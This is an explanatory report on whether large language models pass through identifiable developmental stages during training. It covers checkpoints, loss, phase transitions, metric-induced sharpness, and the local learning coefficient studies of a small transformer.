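# Whether discrete developmental stages remain identifiable in large language models

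## How a language model is trained, and what its checkpoints record

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which split text into short pieces and process each piece using information from the pieces before it. Training takes weeks or months, and the finished model is only the network's last state. Researchers who have followed small transformers through training report a few fairly distinct periods: the network first learns which words are common and which tend to follow which, and later begins to copy patterns from earlier in the same text. They disagree about whether such stages remain identifiable in models with more than a billion parameters. A network of that size learns many skills, and if it learns them at overlapping times, the stages may blur into continuous change.

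### Predicting the next token

The pieces are tokens: whole words or fragments of words. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of them, and for any opening stretch of text it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", after which a good model puts a high probability on "sugar". The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6, and a correct prediction made with certainty costs nothing. The average over all N tokens of a test set is the aggregate loss:

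L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, illustrates the range of losses. Its largest model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so an untrained network that spread its probability evenly would have a loss of 12.4 nats per token. Near the end of the main training run, the logged training loss averaged 0.98. If that figure is in nats, the usual unit, the model gave the right token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 38 percent. Loss depends heavily on the text, so losses on different data are not comparable.

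The probabilities come out of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers with which the network multiplies and adds its way from input to output. They start at random values. In each training step the training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss on it, works out for every parameter in which direction a small change would lower that loss, and moves all of them a little way in that direction at once. In its simplest form the rule is

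θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) × g(t)

where θ stands for all the parameters, g for the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter) and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move. The optimisers in actual use also smooth and rescale g with running averages over recent steps. Nothing in the rule refers to grammar, arithmetic or copying. Whatever order a model acquires these in, the order comes from the data, the network and the learning rate together.

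Training progress is usually better measured in tokens than in steps, because the number of tokens in a step varies between projects. The token count is the number of steps multiplied by the number of tokens in a batch. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models for which every batch held 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens. Step 1,000 therefore falls at about 2.1 billion tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps comes to about 300 billion. One step of the largest K2-Horizon model covers 33.6 million tokens, sixteen times as many as a Pythia step.

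### Layers, attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token position the network keeps a long list of numbers, 5,120 of them in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, and this list runs through the whole stack. It is called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes an increment and adds it, so that nothing overwrites the earlier contents wholesale. In Pythia, leaving out some rescaling, layer l does this:

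x(l+1) = x(l) + A(x(l)) + M(x(l))

Here A is the layer's attention part and M is its feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Many other transformers run the two in sequence. Each layer only adds to what is there, so neighbouring layers hold very similar states. This is why Song, Li and colleagues (2026) can treat the passage through the layers as a nearly continuous flow in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. After the last layer, the network converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

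Attention moves information from one position to another, and each layer divides this work among several attention heads. For the current position, a head scores every earlier position for relevance, turns the scores into weights, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the residual stream. Researchers can describe what some trained heads do. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. The eight Pythia models in the 2023 paper range from 6 layers of 8 heads, or 48 in all, to 36 layers of 40 heads, or 1,440. A claim that "the network" changed at some moment is much easier to check in the smallest model, but it also covers far fewer heads.

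### The learning rate and the change of data

Developers usually begin training with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from almost nothing to its peak over a few thousand steps, and end with a decay. Schedules differ in between. Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, so it falls through most of the run. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) objects to this kind of schedule because it ties the curve to a stopping point fixed in advance, and because any checkpoint from the middle of the run has already gone through part of the decay. The LLM-jp-4 team instead used a 2,000-step warm-up, a long stretch at a constant rate, and a separate decay only where it wanted a completed model. This makes checkpoints from the constant stretch comparable with one another. For five of its six models, the K2-Horizon team held the learning rate at its peak to the end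 of the main run and averaged the last few checkpoints as a substitute for the decay.

The training text also changes during training. The main run, called pretraining, uses a broad mixture of mostly web pages. A shorter period on more carefully chosen text follows, usually called midtraining, and often another on long documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the OLMo 3 models had up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and 50 or 100 billion of long documents, depending on the model's size.

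A switch of this kind can make a measured quantity jump with hardly any change in the network. The K2-Horizon team replaced the data mixture of its largest model after 7.05 trillion tokens, reset the optimiser's running averages and warmed the learning rate up again. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps on the old mixture and 1.10 over the first 100 steps on the new one. The learning rate was still far below its peak during those 100 steps, so the parameters had barely moved, and the jump mostly reflects harder text. Developers also call these planned periods "stages", but developmental stages are unplanned, although the training schedule may well affect when they begin.

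### What a checkpoint records

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one point during training. Anyone who has it can run the model as it was at that moment on any text, and can inspect or modify its internals. Trott and a co-author used Pythia checkpoints to study how models tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The ability began to show at around step 1,000. They then disabled the attention heads that linked the ambiguous word to its cue at every checkpoint they examined. This did not reduce performance early in training, before the ability had developed, but it did later. They needed the earlier checkpoints to find out when the heads began to matter, because the finished model could have shown only that they do.

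Researchers can date a change only to the interval between two saved checkpoints. The record also leaves out training that engineers discarded. Large training runs suffer from loss spikes, sudden jumps in the loss that usually pass within a few steps, and engineers often respond by resuming from an earlier checkpoint. On the largest K2-Horizon model, the team went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times during pretraining, once by 4,217 steps. In the first part of that run, 69 percent of the spikes lie on branches that the team later discarded. The published series includes only the path that led to the final model.

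### The open models

When developers release a model, most publish only its final parameters. Laboratories do not normally publish checkpoints of their frontier models, so statements about developmental stages in those models are extrapolations from a fairly small group of open models.

Pythia is the oldest of the relevant model families and still the best suited to studying early training. The 2023 release contains eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each in two versions trained on slightly different copies of the data. Within each version, all sizes saw the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at initialisation, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps thereafter. Up to step 2,000, each checkpoint comes at about twice the step count of the previous one, but at step 10,000 the next checkpoint is only 10% further on.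 A change that begins and ends between steps 1,000 and 2,000 would therefore appear as a single jump, and Trott's result falls close to that range.

Biderman and colleagues trained each model size and version once. They decided against repeating the runs with different random starting values, estimating that 25 repetitions would cost about $10 million. Others have since repeated the runs for some of the Pythia models, but for the largest ones it remains hard to distinguish what is typical of the size from what happened in one run.

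The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are trained on amounts of text closer to current practice. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, about twenty times Pythia's total, and OLMo 3 comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion. But their public checkpoints start late. According to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), the first available checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model comes after 1 billion tokens. Pythia reaches that point at about step 480, by which time it has saved nine checkpoints after initialisation. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) saw the probabilities of correct word forms start to rise in Pythia before about 100 million tokens. They could not look for the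 same rise in OLMo 3 because no checkpoints from that early are public.

The biggest K2-Horizon model now appears to be the largest model with a published series of checkpoints. Combs (2026) reported its release in September in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*. It has about 375 billion parameters, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and comes with 68 checkpoints from throughout its development. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many alternative feed-forward blocks and use only a few for each token, so about 23 billion parameters are active at a time. Arcee's Trinity Large is bigger, at 400 billion parameters, but VentureBeat describes a single raw checkpoint released alongside it and no series. BLOOM, which uses all its parameters for every token, reached 176 billion in 2022, though Biderman and colleagues report as few as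 eight checkpoints per model for that family. The newsletter Interconnects lists several checkpoints for K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter predecessor of K2-Horizon, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another open model of that size with intermediate checkpoints.

| Family | Largest model (parameters) | Pretraining tokens | Published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 154 per model, starting at initialisation |
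| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | up to 6 trillion | a series; for the 7-billion model it starts at 1 billion tokens |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion | a series without the earliest part of training |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion, 23 billion active | 15.1 trillion | 68 for the largest model |

Despite its size, K2-Horizon is not the best source of evidence on early stages, because its team usually kept only one checkpoint every 5,000 steps for the long term. For the largest model, that is one every 168 billion tokens, more than half of Pythia's entire run. Small models change fastest in the first few billion tokens, and K2-Horizon probably has no public checkpoints from that period. Most of the evidence on developmental stages above a billion parameters therefore comes from models of between 1 and 13 billion. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) is typical. It draws on Pythia,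 OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and two older 7-billion-parameter models, with about 20 checkpoints of each from the first trillion tokens.

### The stage view and the overlap view

The aggregate loss does not show whether a model learns in stages. As Trott points out, an average over all tokens would look much the same whether the model learned parts of speech, grammar and word meanings together or one after another. Four of the K2-Horizon models, with between 3.7 and 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. Their loss curves fall smoothly apart from the spikes, and they nearly coincided when the team divided each model's loss by its final value.

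The stage view is that large models pass through a few network-wide stages that researchers can identify, as small models seem to. The title of *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) comes close to stating this view. If it is right, researchers could use a small set of measurements to place a checkpoint in its stage, and what they learn about a stage in a small model would have a fair chance of applying to a large one.

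According to the overlap view, a large model goes through so many transitions (comparatively fast changes in one measured quantity), at so many different times, that together they produce continuous change. If so, the position of any stage boundary would depend more on what researchers chose to measure than on the network. To find out when a model acquired a particular ability, they would have to track that ability separately.

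## What counts as a developmental stage

Supporters of the stage view and of the overlap view could agree on every measured curve and still disagree about stages, because the word has several meanings. In this report, a transition is a comparatively fast change in one measured quantity between two periods of slower change. The score on a single task can go through a transition while the rest of the network changes slowly. The transition width is the time between 10 and 90 percent of the change, measured on the logarithm of training time unless stated otherwise. A developmental stage is a period of training, bounded by transitions, in which many parts or behaviours of the network change in one characteristic way. This definition concerns the whole network, so a single curve cannot establish a stage. A stage boundary is the point that separates two stages.

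Researchers differ on which part of a curve marks a stage boundary. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracks the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a small language model. This coefficient measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens, and a lower value means a simpler solution. The paper places boundaries at plateaus, where the coefficient briefly stops rising or falling, so the fast change happens within a stage. Using the steepest points of the same curve would put boundaries in the middle of those stages. Either convention can work, but dates from one are not comparable with dates from the other.

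A proposed stage might have to meet four conditions:

- Sharpness: the changes at its boundaries are short compared with the periods on either side.
- Synchrony: several measures that could have changed at different times change together.
- Recurrence: the same boundaries appear in the same order when researchers repeat the training with different random starting values.
- Distinct content: researchers can state what the network learns in this period that it does not learn before or after.

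A supporter of the overlap view can accept that individual transitions are sharp. The disagreement is mostly about synchrony.

### Phase transitions and bifurcations

Many papers call any fast change in a network a phase transition, but the term is stricter in physics. Physicists describe a system by an order parameter, a large-scale quantity such as the density of water, and track it as a control parameter such as temperature varies. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps at a critical value of the control parameter. In a second-order transition, it moves away from zero continuously, while its fluctuations diverge. Both involve a singularity, a point where the curve or one of its derivatives is discontinuous. Such singularities exist only in the limit of infinite system size.

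Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, carries this over to neural networks. For a network of size s, the measured ability A is a smooth function of some condition λ, and only the limiting curve changes sharply, at a critical value λc. Near that value, leaving out smaller corrections,

A(λ) ≈ F((λ − λc) × s^(1/ν))

where F is a fixed curve and the exponent ν sets how quickly the transition narrows. The width shrinks in proportion to s^(−1/ν), so with ν = 2 a network a hundred times larger would have a transition a tenth as wide. A single network cannot show a phase transition in this sense, however abruptly it changes. The evidence would have to come from a series of sizes in which the transition narrows according to such a law.

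A bifurcation does not require infinite size. Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004), in *Modeling developmental transitions in adaptive resonance theory*, define it as a qualitative change in a system's equilibrium behaviour that emerges from gradual change in a control parameter. The standard example in developmental psychology is the cusp. As van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, write it, its equilibria solve

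X³ − aX − b = 0

where X is the behaviour and a and b are control parameters. Suppose that a stays at 3 while b rises slowly from −3. At first there is one equilibrium, near X = −2.1. Between b = −2 and b = 2 there are three, two of them stable, and the system stays on the lower one. At b = 2 the lower equilibrium disappears at X = −1, and the system jumps to X = 2. If b then falls again, the system stays on the upper branch until b = −2, where it drops from 1 to −2. This lag between the upward and the downward jump is hysteresis, and a curve that merely rises steeply does not have it.

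Training fits this picture poorly. An experimenter can hold b constant until the system settles, or reverse it, but can't do either with the number of training steps. The parameters rarely settle between checkpoints. A fast change could be a bifurcation, or the parameters could have crossed a steep part of a fixed loss surface.

### Tests for discontinuity

Psychologists faced a similar problem with children. According to Piaget's theory, children develop in stages separated by discontinuous change. Brainerd objected in 1978 that a discontinuity in behaviour was untestable, because nobody could distinguish it from a continuous acceleration. In reply, van der Maas and Molenaar used eight "catastrophe flags", observable signs that follow from models such as the cusp. A sudden jump and a two-peaked distribution of scores are necessary signs of a discontinuity, but fast continuous change can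 produce both. Hysteresis, they argue, is unique to catastrophe models.

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, used tests based on catastrophe theory to look for stage transitions in a neural network. They repeated McClelland's simulations of the balance scale task, in which a child or a network sees weights at various distances from a pivot and predicts which side will fall. Young children seem to consider only the number of weights, and later begin to use distance when the numbers are equal. Raijmakers and colleagues found no evidence of stage transitions in the network's performance, although similar analyses of children had found them. Hoogland and colleagues cite the paper to show that the idea of networks developing in stages has a long history, even though its result was negative. McClelland's version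 of the network had only four hidden units, so the result is weak evidence about transformers.

These tests are less decisive than they seemed. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*, Schapiro and McClelland (2009) added random noise to the same network and let it gradually adjust its attention to weight and distance during a test session. The network showed hysteresis in about 2 percent of 1,680 sessions and sudden jumps in about 5 percent. Among 314 children, the figures were 2 and 8 percent. The network does not switch between discrete rules, yet it produced the flag that was supposed to be conclusive. These effects arose within test sessions, while the connection weights were frozen, so they do not show how training proceeds. But they make strict discontinuity a bad criterion for sharpness, since a continuous process can produce even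 its best behavioural signs. A narrow transition width is a weaker requirement, and researchers can measure it.

### The time axis

Whether a transition looks narrow depends on the time axis. Take a score that follows a logistic curve in natural-log time, with its midpoint at step 2,000 and a scale of 0.2:

y(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln t − ln 2,000) / 0.2))

The score reaches 10 percent at about step 1,290 and 90 percent at about step 3,100. In a run of 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's, this rise of about 1,800 steps takes up 1.3 percent of a linear time axis and about 7 percent of a log axis that starts at step 1. It therefore looks like a near-vertical jump at the left edge of the linear plot but a fairly gentle S-curve on the log plot. At Pythia's checkpoints for steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, the score would be 3, 50, 88 and 97 percent.

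If the midpoint moves to step 50,000 and the scale stays the same, the rise takes about 45,000 steps, which is 32 percent of the linear axis but still 7 percent of the log axis. In general, a short interval Δt at step t of a run of T steps occupies Δt/T of the linear axis and Δt/(t × ln T) of the log axis. The two shares are equal at t = T/ln T, around step 12,000 in Pythia's run. Transitions look sharper on the linear axis before that step and on the log axis after it.

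Training slows down as it goes on, which is a reason to prefer log time but does not prove that it is the right axis. Percentages of log time also depend on where the axis begins. If it starts at step 100, the first rise described above takes up 12 percent of the axis instead of 7. A ratio of steps does not depend on the starting point. Here, the score reaches 90 percent at 2.4 times the step at which it reached 10 percent.

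The choice of axis can also move boundaries. The example is steepest at step 2,000 in log time and at about step 1,840 in linear time. An exact plateau stays in place because the slope in log time is t times the slope in linear time, so both are zero at the same point. However, Hoogland and colleagues also accept points where the slope in log time is merely small. The factor t makes the slope of a slow drift larger late in training, so some of these approximate plateaus could appear or disappear on a different axis.

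### Sharpness from the scoring rule

A scoring rule can make gradual learning look sudden. This argument began in a debate about model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, which makes it impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that much of the apparent suddenness came from the metrics. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that the rule gives credit only if all L tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the expected score is p^L. For ten tokens:

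| Probability per token | Exact match on ten tokens | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

On a test of 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily from five to one, while exact match rises from near zero to about a third. Token errors in real models are not independent, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge, but assuming independence still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

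"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the metric, using GPT-3 models of different sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores jumped with model size under exact match, but improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, which roughly counts the wrong tokens. With more test questions, every model scored above chance even under exact match. In the benchmark collection BIG-Bench, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the correct option has the highest probability.

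The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model, where it changes both the timing and the width of a transition. If p follows the logistic curve of the previous example, it reaches one half at step 2,000, but exact match on ten tokens doesn't reach one half until about step 3,390. The width of the transition in log time also shrinks from 0.88 to 0.64. Two tasks that depend on the same skill could therefore have transitions well over a thousand steps apart just because one requires longer answers.

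Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the notion of emergence. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth some of the jumps but that other discontinuities persist, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. A sharp jump in score can also matter in itself, since a ten-digit sum with one wrong digit is wrong. But a developmental stage requires a change in the network, and a sharp jump in score alone is not evidence of one. Zhao asks for an internal mechanism whose growth predicts the ability, and for interventions on that mechanism. Trott provides evidence of this kind by showing that disabling certain attention heads reduced performance only after the ability had developed.

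### A claimed discontinuity, and the problem of synchrony

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, tried to meet both objections by using a linear time axis and measures without a pass/fail threshold. They trained a transformer of 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, with five random seeds and 600 training steps. At each checkpoint they generated text and classed a word as correct if it occurs in the corpus. They counted correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events and has an index of dispersion D (the variance divided by the mean) of 1.

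The paper reports a discontinuity at steps 230 to 250 that does not appear in the loss. Around that point, the average length of correct words rises from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, the variety of incorrect words peaks, and both D and the divergence from the Poisson distribution show a kink. Over the whole run, D falls from near 1 to below 1 for correct words and moves in the opposite direction for incorrect words.

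The linear axis was the stricter choice here, because T/ln T is only about 94 in a run of 600 steps. The measures are a bigger problem. If each word in a window is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the counts follow a binomial rather than a Poisson distribution, and D is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect words. A smooth rise in q from near 0 to near 1 would then produce the exchange that Hong and Hong observed, without any reorganisation of the network. The kink would still need an explanation, and its timing is rather imprecise, since they describe step 300 as still approaching the transition and place the fastest growth of the correct vocabulary between steps 250 and 400. They acknowledge that they tested one architecture on one dataset and did not link their statistics to changes inside the network.

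This case is hard to judge by synchrony, which is informative only among measures that could have changed at different times. Several measures did change at about the same time, but the share of correct words affects nearly all of them, so their agreement is little more evidence than a single observation.

The opposite problem arises with parts that belong together but change at different times. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, heads that attend to the previous token form in one stage and induction heads form in the next, although both work together in a single circuit. Depending on the measure, this is one long event or two shorter ones. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand how far apart in log time two transitions can be and still count as simultaneous. They also need to allow for delays caused by scoring, such as the gap between steps 2,000 and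 3,390 above.

### Recurrence and distinct content

Hoogland and colleagues found similar stage divisions when they repeated training with other seeds. We also need a rule for what counts as similar. It makes more sense to compare the order and content of the stages than to require the same boundaries at the same step, since a run may simply be faster or slower. Runs should be compared one by one, because if each has a sharp transition at a different time, their average rises gradually.

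A change that only some runs undergo is harder to classify. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists two-peaked distributions across seeds, where some runs do well, others do badly, and few fall in between, among the discontinuities that remain when the metric is changed. The transition may be real in the runs that have it. But if half of the runs finish training without it, it cannot mark a stage that models of that kind generally pass through. Researchers with only one run of a large model cannot tell whether other runs would undergo the same change.

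A developmental stage must have distinct content, and a purely mathematical division of a curve can fail to meet this condition. Plateaus in the LLC divided the small language model's training into five stages, but Hoogland and colleagues' summary of what the model learns, from word pairs to the induction circuit, covers only the first four. The fifth may have content that nobody has described yet, or it may be a feature of the curve that does not correspond to anything the model learns. More measurements could reveal content in the fifth stage, but failing to find any would not prove that there is none.

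Stages can also differ in content without a sharp boundary between them. A network might mostly learn word pairs at first and mostly learn to copy later, with a long overlap in between. Researchers could then assign most checkpoints to one stage or the other, but any exact boundary would be arbitrary. Training could still have stages in this weaker sense, provided that the overlaps are short compared with the stages.

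## Stages found in a small transformer

The most detailed case for stages comes from a language model with about 3 million parameters, one four-thousandth the size of the largest Pythia model. It has two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward blocks. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, a revision of their 2024 paper, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. They divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC), then looked for changes in what the model could do and how it worked. This order left them less room to choose boundaries that suited an interpretation.

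### The local learning coefficient

Take a setting w* of the parameters at which the loss ℓ is lowest within some neighbourhood. Now allow the loss to be higher by a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of all nearby settings that stay within it. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant c does not affect it, and m, which equals 1 in the examples below, adds only a logarithmic correction.

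If a model has one parameter, w, and the loss is w², the settings within the tolerance ε run from −√ε to √ε. That is a length of 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 cuts the first length to a tenth, from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only to about a third, from 0.63 to 0.2. The quartic minimum is more degenerate, meaning that the parameter can move further without much effect on the loss. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to the LLC.

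In these simple cases the contributions add up. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and a minimum that is quadratic in d independent directions has an LLC of d/2. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of parameters in effective use, which is why researchers treat it as a measure of complexity. It does not measure curvature, since w² and 100w² both have an LLC of 1/2 even though the valley of 100w² is ten times narrower.

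The small language model's estimated LLC rose by less than 60 over the training run. By comparison, a minimum that was quadratic in all 3 million directions would have an LLC of 1.5 million. The estimates come from random sampling around each checkpoint, and differences between checkpoints are easier to interpret than the absolute values.

### Why Bayesian learning can jump

The reason for expecting stages in the LLC comes from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian inference developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. A Bayesian learner does not adjust a single setting of the parameters. It gives every setting a prior probability and reweights them all by how well they fit the n samples seen so far, and the result is the posterior. For a region W of parameter space, with prior φ and average loss ℓₙ on the samples, the free energy is

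Fₙ(W) = −log ∫ exp(−n × ℓₙ(w)) × φ(w) dw, with the integral taken over W

The lower the free energy of a region, the more posterior probability it holds. Watanabe's formula approximates this quantity for a region around a minimum w* when n is large:

Fₙ(W) ≈ n × ℓₙ(w*) + λ × log n

The first term penalizes regions with high loss and the second penalizes complex ones. Because n grows faster than log n, loss matters more as samples accumulate.

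Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than a simple one but an LLC higher by 10. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 10 log n, at about 9,100 samples. By this formula, the odds are about 19,000 to 1 for the simple solution at 8,000 samples and about 2,700 to 1 for the complex one at 10,000. The posterior moves almost entirely from one region to the other as the data grows by a quarter, even though the two losses stay the same. With several candidate solutions, learning could be a series of such jumps, each to a lower loss and a higher LLC.

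Applying this to transformer training is an analogy, as Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge. The posterior covers the whole parameter space, while gradient training moves a single setting of the parameters in small steps and may never reach a region that the posterior favours. The n in the formula is also the number of samples, not training steps. Murfet, one of the paper's authors, distinguishes Bayesian phase transitions, in which the posterior shifts, from dynamical ones, in which successive critical points of the loss influence the training path. Murfet calls the link between them "not obvious", but thinks that a Bayesian transition may often underlie a dynamical one. The best evidence for a link that Hoogland and colleagues cite comes from small autoencoders, which compress their input and reconstruct it. Both Bayesian learning and gradient training went through rapid transitions in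 these networks, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the same points.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes a method that models the optimiser as an idealised Bayesian learner, derives predictions about stages, and tests them in real training. This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, but a successful test supports the prediction more than it supports the Bayesian explanation, since other theories may predict the same stages.

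Even for Bayesian learning, the formula becomes exact only as n goes to infinity, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that its errors at realistic amounts of data could be very large in networks with many parameters. The LLC is also defined only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates by keeping the sampler close to each checkpoint, but they consider it an open question why this works.

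### From the LLC curve to stage boundaries

To find stage boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at a series of checkpoints, fitted a smooth curve to the noisy estimates, and computed the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed boundaries at plateaus, where the slope was zero or within a chosen tolerance of zero. They acknowledge that the outcome depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time axis and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further human judgement.

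It divided the training of the language model as follows:

| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss (nats) | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Word-pair statistics |
| 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position; common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
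| 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |

The boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are a peak and a trough of the LLC curve. At steps 900 and 17,000, the curve only levels off between two rises, so those boundaries depend more on the choice of tolerance. A stricter setting might merge the first two stages, even though what the model learned differs more clearly between them than between the third and fourth.

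Most of this would not have been visible in the loss. The loss fell by an average of 0.43 nats per doubling of the step count in the second stage, 0.47 in the third and 0.40 in the fourth. Those rates are nearly the same, but the LLC rose by about 8 per doubling in the second stage, fell in the third, and rose by about 9 per doubling in the fourth. Whatever happened at steps 6,500 and 8,500 changed the geometry of the loss near the current parameters much more than the speed of learning.

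### What the model learned in each stage

During the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. Hoogland and colleagues counted token pairs in the training data and measured how closely the model's predictions matched those frequencies. The match was closest around the end of this first stage, when the cross-entropy was only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. The vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, so many ordinary words are split in two. The model learned, for example, to complete "ab" with "out" and "des" with "ire".

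Token positions don't help a model that predicts only from word pairs. The network stores positions in a learned table, and until about step 900, replacing the whole table with zeros barely changed the loss. After that, the loss with and without the table diverged. The model also became much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens, such as the pieces of "Linux" and "Python". To check that this was more than a general improvement in using context, the researchers compared the loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences with the loss at the same position in ordinary text.

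In the third stage, two heads in the first layer began to attend strongly to the previous token, and this attention grew stronger in the fourth. Two heads in the second layer then became induction heads. The researchers measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, and this difference fell clearly in the fourth stage. In one sample text, the model improved at completing the name "Dursley" after its first appearance.

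The two halves of the induction circuit developed less separately in time than the table suggests. The heads involved began reading from and writing to shared parts of the residual stream in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of the circuit. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes this coupling as rising gradually from about step 2,000, with a marked change of slope near step 8,500. That is consistent with a real boundary there, but it also means that the circuit formed over an eightfold increase in training time, from about step 2,000 to step 17,000.

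Wang and colleagues studied the same model with a different method. For each attention head and each token in its context, they measured how small changes to the head's parameters affect the loss on that token relative to the average loss. For checkpoints near the ends of the first, third, fourth and fifth stages, they drew two-dimensional maps that place tokens with similar responses across all 16 heads close together. The maps showed the induction circuit, as expected. They also showed a cluster that the earlier study had missed, made up of space and newline tokens arranged by how many such tokens come before them. The model seems to have learned to count spaces. The responses for these tokens began to shift at around step 1,000, and the cluster had separated by step 9,000.

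This discovery makes the empty fifth stage less puzzling. The loss fell by 0.34 nats in that stage, nearly as much as in the fourth, so something must have improved. Between step 17,500 and the end of training, the cluster of spacing tokens joined the rest of the map at a second place, in a region of newlines. This is only a candidate for what the model learned late in training, because the mapping technique can distort distances and Wang and colleagues do not fully explain how the counting works.

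### Other runs and a second model

Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model with five random seeds, which changed the starting parameters and the order of the data. The first four stages appeared in all five runs. In three of them the procedure split the fifth stage further, but the LLC estimates are noisy late in training and the researchers draw no conclusion from the split. The agreement on the third stage is the most valuable, because a drop of 1.57 after a rise of nearly 50 could easily be noise in a single run but is unlikely to appear in the same place five times by chance. Wang and colleagues also found very similar maps for four seeds, although different heads performed the same function in different runs.

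The second model in the study, a transformer with about 50,000 parameters, learned to do linear regression from examples in its context. Each sequence contains pairs (x, y) in which y is a linear function of x plus noise. The coefficients change with every sequence, so the model has to infer the relationship from the earlier pairs to predict the last y. The LLC curve again showed five stages, ending at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000, 320,000 and 500,000, and they were consistent across all five seeds. The model first learned to predict zero regardless of context, which is the best guess possible without using the examples. In the second stage it learned to use them.

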